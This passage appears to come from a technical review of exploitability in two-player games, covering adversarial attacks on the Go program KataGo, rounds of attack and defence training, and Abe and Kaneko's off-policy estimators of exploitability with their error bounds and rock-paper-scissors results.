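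The nine-round defence also shows how a weak attacker can make a policy look safe. When the victim searched 4,096 positions per move, a newly trained attacker won only 4% of its games, a payoff of −0.92, which is useless as a lower bound on exploitability. The attacker from the ninth round won 59% against the same victim with the same search. The defence also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from.

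Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. But none of the defended programs withstood a newly trained attacker. The newest network they attacked, from May 2024, had trained on positions from their earlier attacks, and it still lost more than half its games when searching 65,536 positions per move. Faster ways of finding weaknesses might help, because a defender could then train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for situations that a policy handles badly.

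Tseng and colleagues propose judging a program by how much computing an attacker needs to beat it, for instance in half of its games. A copy of the program wins half of its games against the original, so reaching that win rate never takes more computing than training the program itself. The measure complements exploitability, which counts a weakness in full even if finding it would take more computing than anyone has, and KataGo does badly on both.

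### Why the theorems still hold

The attacks do not contradict the theorems, because KataGo does not meet their assumptions. Go has far too many positions to keep a separate visit count for each, so the bounds for finite games only limit exploitability to its largest possible value, which is 2 here. The 1.88 is below that limit.

KataGo's training also lacks the optimism about unexplored states that the proofs rely on. Its network assigns a definite value to every position, including kinds that rarely appeared in training. If it wrongly rates the ring as safe, its self-play opponent, which is the same network, has no reason to attack it. The position then seldom comes up, so the mistake remains. Tseng and colleagues likewise suspect self-play, since changing the type of network did not help. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using methods designed to approximate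 an equilibrium.

The nine rounds of attack and defence are a rough version of the training in *The Power of Exploiter*, but that paper's guarantee requires exact optimization, which is not feasible for a neural network playing Go.

### Estimating exploitability from recorded games

Training an attacker requires a copy of the policy and a game in which to play against it. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2021) considers the case where the only data are records of earlier games played with other policies.

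They start by reweighting the recorded games. To estimate what a deviation μ′ would earn against ν, they weight each game by its probability under μ′ and ν divided by its probability under the policies that produced it. If the recorded row player mixed evenly in matching pennies and μ′ always shows heads, games with heads count double and games with tails don't count. They use the highest estimate over all candidate deviations as the value of the best response. They then do the same for the other player and add the two results to get the estimated exploitability.

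The weights multiply from step to step, so they soon become extreme. Over ten rounds of matching pennies, only about one recorded game in 1,024 has heads every time, and that game gets a weight of 1,024. Abe and Kaneko therefore use two estimators that first fit a model of the action values and use the weights only to correct the model's errors. The doubly robust estimator still multiplies the weights over the steps. The double reinforcement learning estimator replaces the product with a single ratio that compares how often the new and the recorded policies reach a given state and joint action.

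For both estimators and a sufficiently large number n of recorded games, the error is with probability at least 1 − 2δ no larger than

C (κ + √log(1/δ)) · √(Υ/n)

Here C is a constant, κ measures how rich the set of candidate policies is, and Υ is the largest average squared contribution of a single game to the estimator, over all candidate pairs. Quadrupling the number of games halves the bound.

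The theorem assumes that no candidate policy makes an action more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was in the records. The recorded players must therefore have tried every action that a deviation might use, so the method still needs data that cover the deviations. The estimate also covers only the candidate policies, so the true exploitability may be higher if the best response isn't among them. However, picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to push the result up, because it favours estimates that are high by chance.

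Abe and Kaneko tested the estimators on rock-paper-scissors, with 100 trials for each number of recorded games. In a single round, the payoffs are fixed, so the fitted model soon becomes almost exact. With 1,000 games, the doubly robust error was about one billionth, compared with 0.044 for simple reweighting. In a two-round version, where the payoffs in the second round depend on the result of the first, the typical errors were much larger. The table gives them in the game's own payoff units:

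| Recorded games | Simple reweighting | Doubly robust | Double reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36.6 | 8.98 | 6.52 |
| 500 | 21.7 | 6.10 | 5.56 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 4.33 | 4.39 |

The doubly robust error roughly halved when the number of games quadrupled, as expected from the 1/√n rate, while the double reinforcement learning error fell by only a third. In this game, the full history can be determined from the current state, so replacing the product of weights with a single ratio has no theoretical advantage. The same estimates can help to choose among candidate pairs of policies. Abe and Kaneko prove that the pair with the lowest estimated exploitability is worse than the best candidate pair by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√n.
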